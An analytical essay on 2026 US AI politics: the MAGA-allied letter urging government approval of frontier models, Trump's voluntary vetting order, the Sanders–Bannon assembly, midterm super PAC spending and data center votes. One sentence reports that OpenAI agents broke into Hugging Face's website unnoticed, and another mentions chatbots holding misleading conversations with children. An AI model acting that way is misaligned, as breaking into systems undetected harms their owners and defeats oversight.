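In mid-May 2026, Humans First sent Donald Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies. They asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, which many safety researchers also want. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* named Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser among the signatories. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also listed Michael Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Around three dozen signatories, more than half of the total, were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

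The letter compares powerful AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control strictly. This argument can persuade people who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, because a model that helps someone design a bioweapon is dangerous enough to justify strict control. The letter accuses "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public, which is Bannon's usual charge against technology executives.

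The letter has little to do with persuasion. In the passages that Axios quotes, the only manipulation mentioned is of financial markets. The longer list of dangers in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* includes "election integrity", which could equally mean AI propaganda or hacked voting machines. Kremer, who denies that Trump lost in 2020, and a safety researcher could both agree to that phrase while worrying about different things.

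### The White House's answer

Axios reported that most White House officials took the opposite view. They thought the United States would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws. Even those who favoured testing models had backed away from requiring government approval.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI models on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in the conservative Daily Signal article *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Two months earlier, Sacks had shared the article accusing Humans First of being a front.

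The narrower order that Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, but only if the developer agrees (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement, which rules out the letter's main request. Whether the arrangement covers a model depends on a secret test of its cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good only at persuading people would not qualify. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models.

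Even the voluntary scheme is hard to attribute to the letter, because Axios had already reported that the White House was considering stricter rules.

The scheme itself then became a source of suspicion. Officials finished the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for their release in September. The details were still secret on 6 October, when Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) described a further request. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass, but it is much harder to justify hiding what companies and officials have agreed to do.

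In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that the White House had asked officials at the federal centre that tests AI models to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre, a division of the Commerce Department, is supposed to be independent, and the story raised doubts about whether it is. If the centre gained the power to approve models while answering to the president, people who fear government control of chatbots would have a concrete reason to oppose the remedy in the letter.

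### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of talks in Washington named for the same cause as the institute's declaration. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The main attractions were Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Bannon, who followed him on stage and praised his summary of the risks. Other speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), published the day before.

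The timing helped the organisers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay promising to slow work on the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed it. One of Amodei's reasons was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone noticing. Bannon treated the essay as a confession, telling Curi that "the Oligarchs" had "lied from the beginning about the dangers" of unrestricted development. But Amodei had warned about those dangers for years, and Bannon himself had relied on the companies' alarming forecasts.

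Trump was unmoved. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that on the day before the assembly he called fears of extinction "a hoax", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Sanders and Bannon agreed that a few very rich people had too much control over AI, but they wanted different remedies.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
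| Who should act at home | Congress | Trump, by executive action |
| Main demand | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Mandatory testing and government approval, as in the May letter |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping | A complete "quarantine" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party |
| Complaint about AI companies | The richest people make the decisions, and tens of millions of jobs may go | The public bears the risk while companies keep the profits |
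| View of Trump | His ignorance about AI is "truly embarrassing" | An ally who should act |

Bannon preferred executive action because he expected legislation to be slow, and he was probably right. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that even acceptable safeguards would take "some time", and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported his view that companies, not Congress, should police safety. But Bannon was asking Trump to act quickly, and Trump had ruled out mandatory approval in June and dismissed the danger the day before. Sanders needed Trump too, since only a president can negotiate a treaty and Trump could veto any bill Congress passed.

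Their plans for China are harder to reconcile. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Sanders's treaty would require working with the Chinese government. A government could use chip restrictions to push China towards a treaty, but only if it was willing to lift them in return, which Bannon's "quarantine" does not offer.

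In the remarks that reporters quoted, neither man mentioned chatbots that change people's political or religious beliefs. Bannon did accuse executives of lying, but he was referring to their public statements, not their products. Deception by chatbots came up in another session, where two parents described the harmful and misleading conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide. The institute's declaration likewise protects children from emotional manipulation but leaves out attempts to change adults' politics.

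The next day a wider group wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Independent audits would do more than White House approval to reassure someone who distrusts whoever is president. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI rules, published the letter. The signatories included Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, as well as the Future of Life Institute, Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI and Toscano's Institute for Family Studies. People from the last three had also signed the May letter to Trump. The two appeals therefore came partly from the same few organisations, which makes their similarity weaker evidence of broad agreement.

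### Campaign money in the midterms

The November elections tested whether supporting AI rules helped candidates. Most of the money came from super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which has ties to Higher Ground Labs, an investor in campaign technology for Democrats. The figures come from official filings collected by Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety work.

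Other totals are larger. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 congressional seats, using a tracker run by Molly White, a critic of the technology and cryptocurrency industries. The $250 million in the headline of *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes cryptocurrency companies, so it is a poor measure of the total for AI alone.

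| Groups | Main sources of money | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding rules for the leading companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
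| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the industry's money a liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The safety side outspent its opponents, but much of its money came from Anthropic, whose donations Humans First asks politicians to refuse. A Republican who sought the safety side's help could therefore end up with support that Bannon's listeners had learned to distrust.

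Public First backed both Republicans and Democrats because it wanted both parties to support AI rules. Gage lists four of its Republican House candidates who lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. Four of its Democrats won, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Gage concludes that backing Republicans who shared the populist right's worries about Big Tech "did not pay off this year". That is a fair account of the results, but it does not show that those worries lost the candidates any votes.

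Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a year when Trump was unpopular. In such a year, a Democrat backed by a safety group would probably do well and a Republican it backed would probably do badly, even if nobody noticed the advertisements. Singer's race in Florida fits this pattern. Public First, a safety group, supported Singer, a Republican, while the industry-funded Leading the Future supported his Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

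The national swing to the Democrats also makes the perfect record of the two groups that attacked candidates less impressive. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio appears on both groups' lists, so they attacked ten people. Nine were Republicans. The swing does not explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favouring the AI industry. The figure would mean more alongside the share of all House Republicans with such records, because if most had them, most of the losers would too. The magazine's ratings also show that Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats, so a voter who only wanted to punish Trump's party would usually have voted against the more pro-industry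 candidate.

A better test would compare similar candidates from the same party, some with the money and some without. Primaries come closer to this because all the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive AI contest was a June primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First, a safety group, spent about $15 million to support him. Although more was spent for Bores than against him, he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

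### What voters said about AI

The industry did worst in local votes on data centers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that the industry lost all but two. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, had no motive to exaggerate the backlash.

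Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek panel that Democratic and Republican areas that restricted data centers had voted similarly. This suggests that the populist right and left can win together on this issue.

In these votes, people objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage rather than to AI persuasion. Someone who trusts ChatGPT completely might still vote against a data center because of the noise. Some participants in focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan called the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. The concern about surveillance is closest to the fears of manipulation, because Joe Allen and others think companies will use personal data to tailor their messages. But refusing a data center gives a town no say over a chatbot's instructions, and its residents can still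 use it.

Polls on how much AI mattered in the election gave very different but compatible results, because a voter can care about many issues but name only one as the most important. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI a crucial or major factor. In NBC's October poll, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, and in a post-election survey by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, 1 percent said AI had driven their vote. The exit poll's wording also matters. Gage describes the question as being about "AI and data centers", while Reason describes it as being about "AI data centers". If Reason is right, someone worried only about her electricity bill could have called the issue a major factor.

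CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities. But campaigning on the issue did not necessarily help candidates. Reason cites an analysis showing that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached and still lost.

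The other members of Newsweek's panel interpreted the results in line with their politics. Andrew Mamo, who advises a group that recruits Democratic candidates, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, but he opposed a national ban on data centers because some areas want them. Nick Penniman, whose cross-party reform group Issue One had signed the September letter to the Senate, wanted a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before their release. Voters may well support such evaluations, but stopping a local data center does not show that they do.

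### Republicans and the new Congress

Even with Democratic majorities, supporters of AI rules that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost, which removes some potential allies, but the local votes give those who remain a reason to distance themselves from the industry.

Josh Hawley had already done so. In September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September he proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that this position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

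After the election, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority. His proposals included a moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The progressive Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a moratorium bill in the House, and the supporters Newsweek mentions were Democrats. A moratorium would also differ from what the May letter sought, because it would limit how much computing power companies could add but still let them release new models from their existing data centers without any test.

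Members of both parties have since formed a caucus on AI, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes growing support for required testing. It cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safeguards for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Joining a caucus carries little risk for a Republican, so a recorded vote for mandatory testing against Trump's wishes would be much better evidence that others in the party share Hawley's position.
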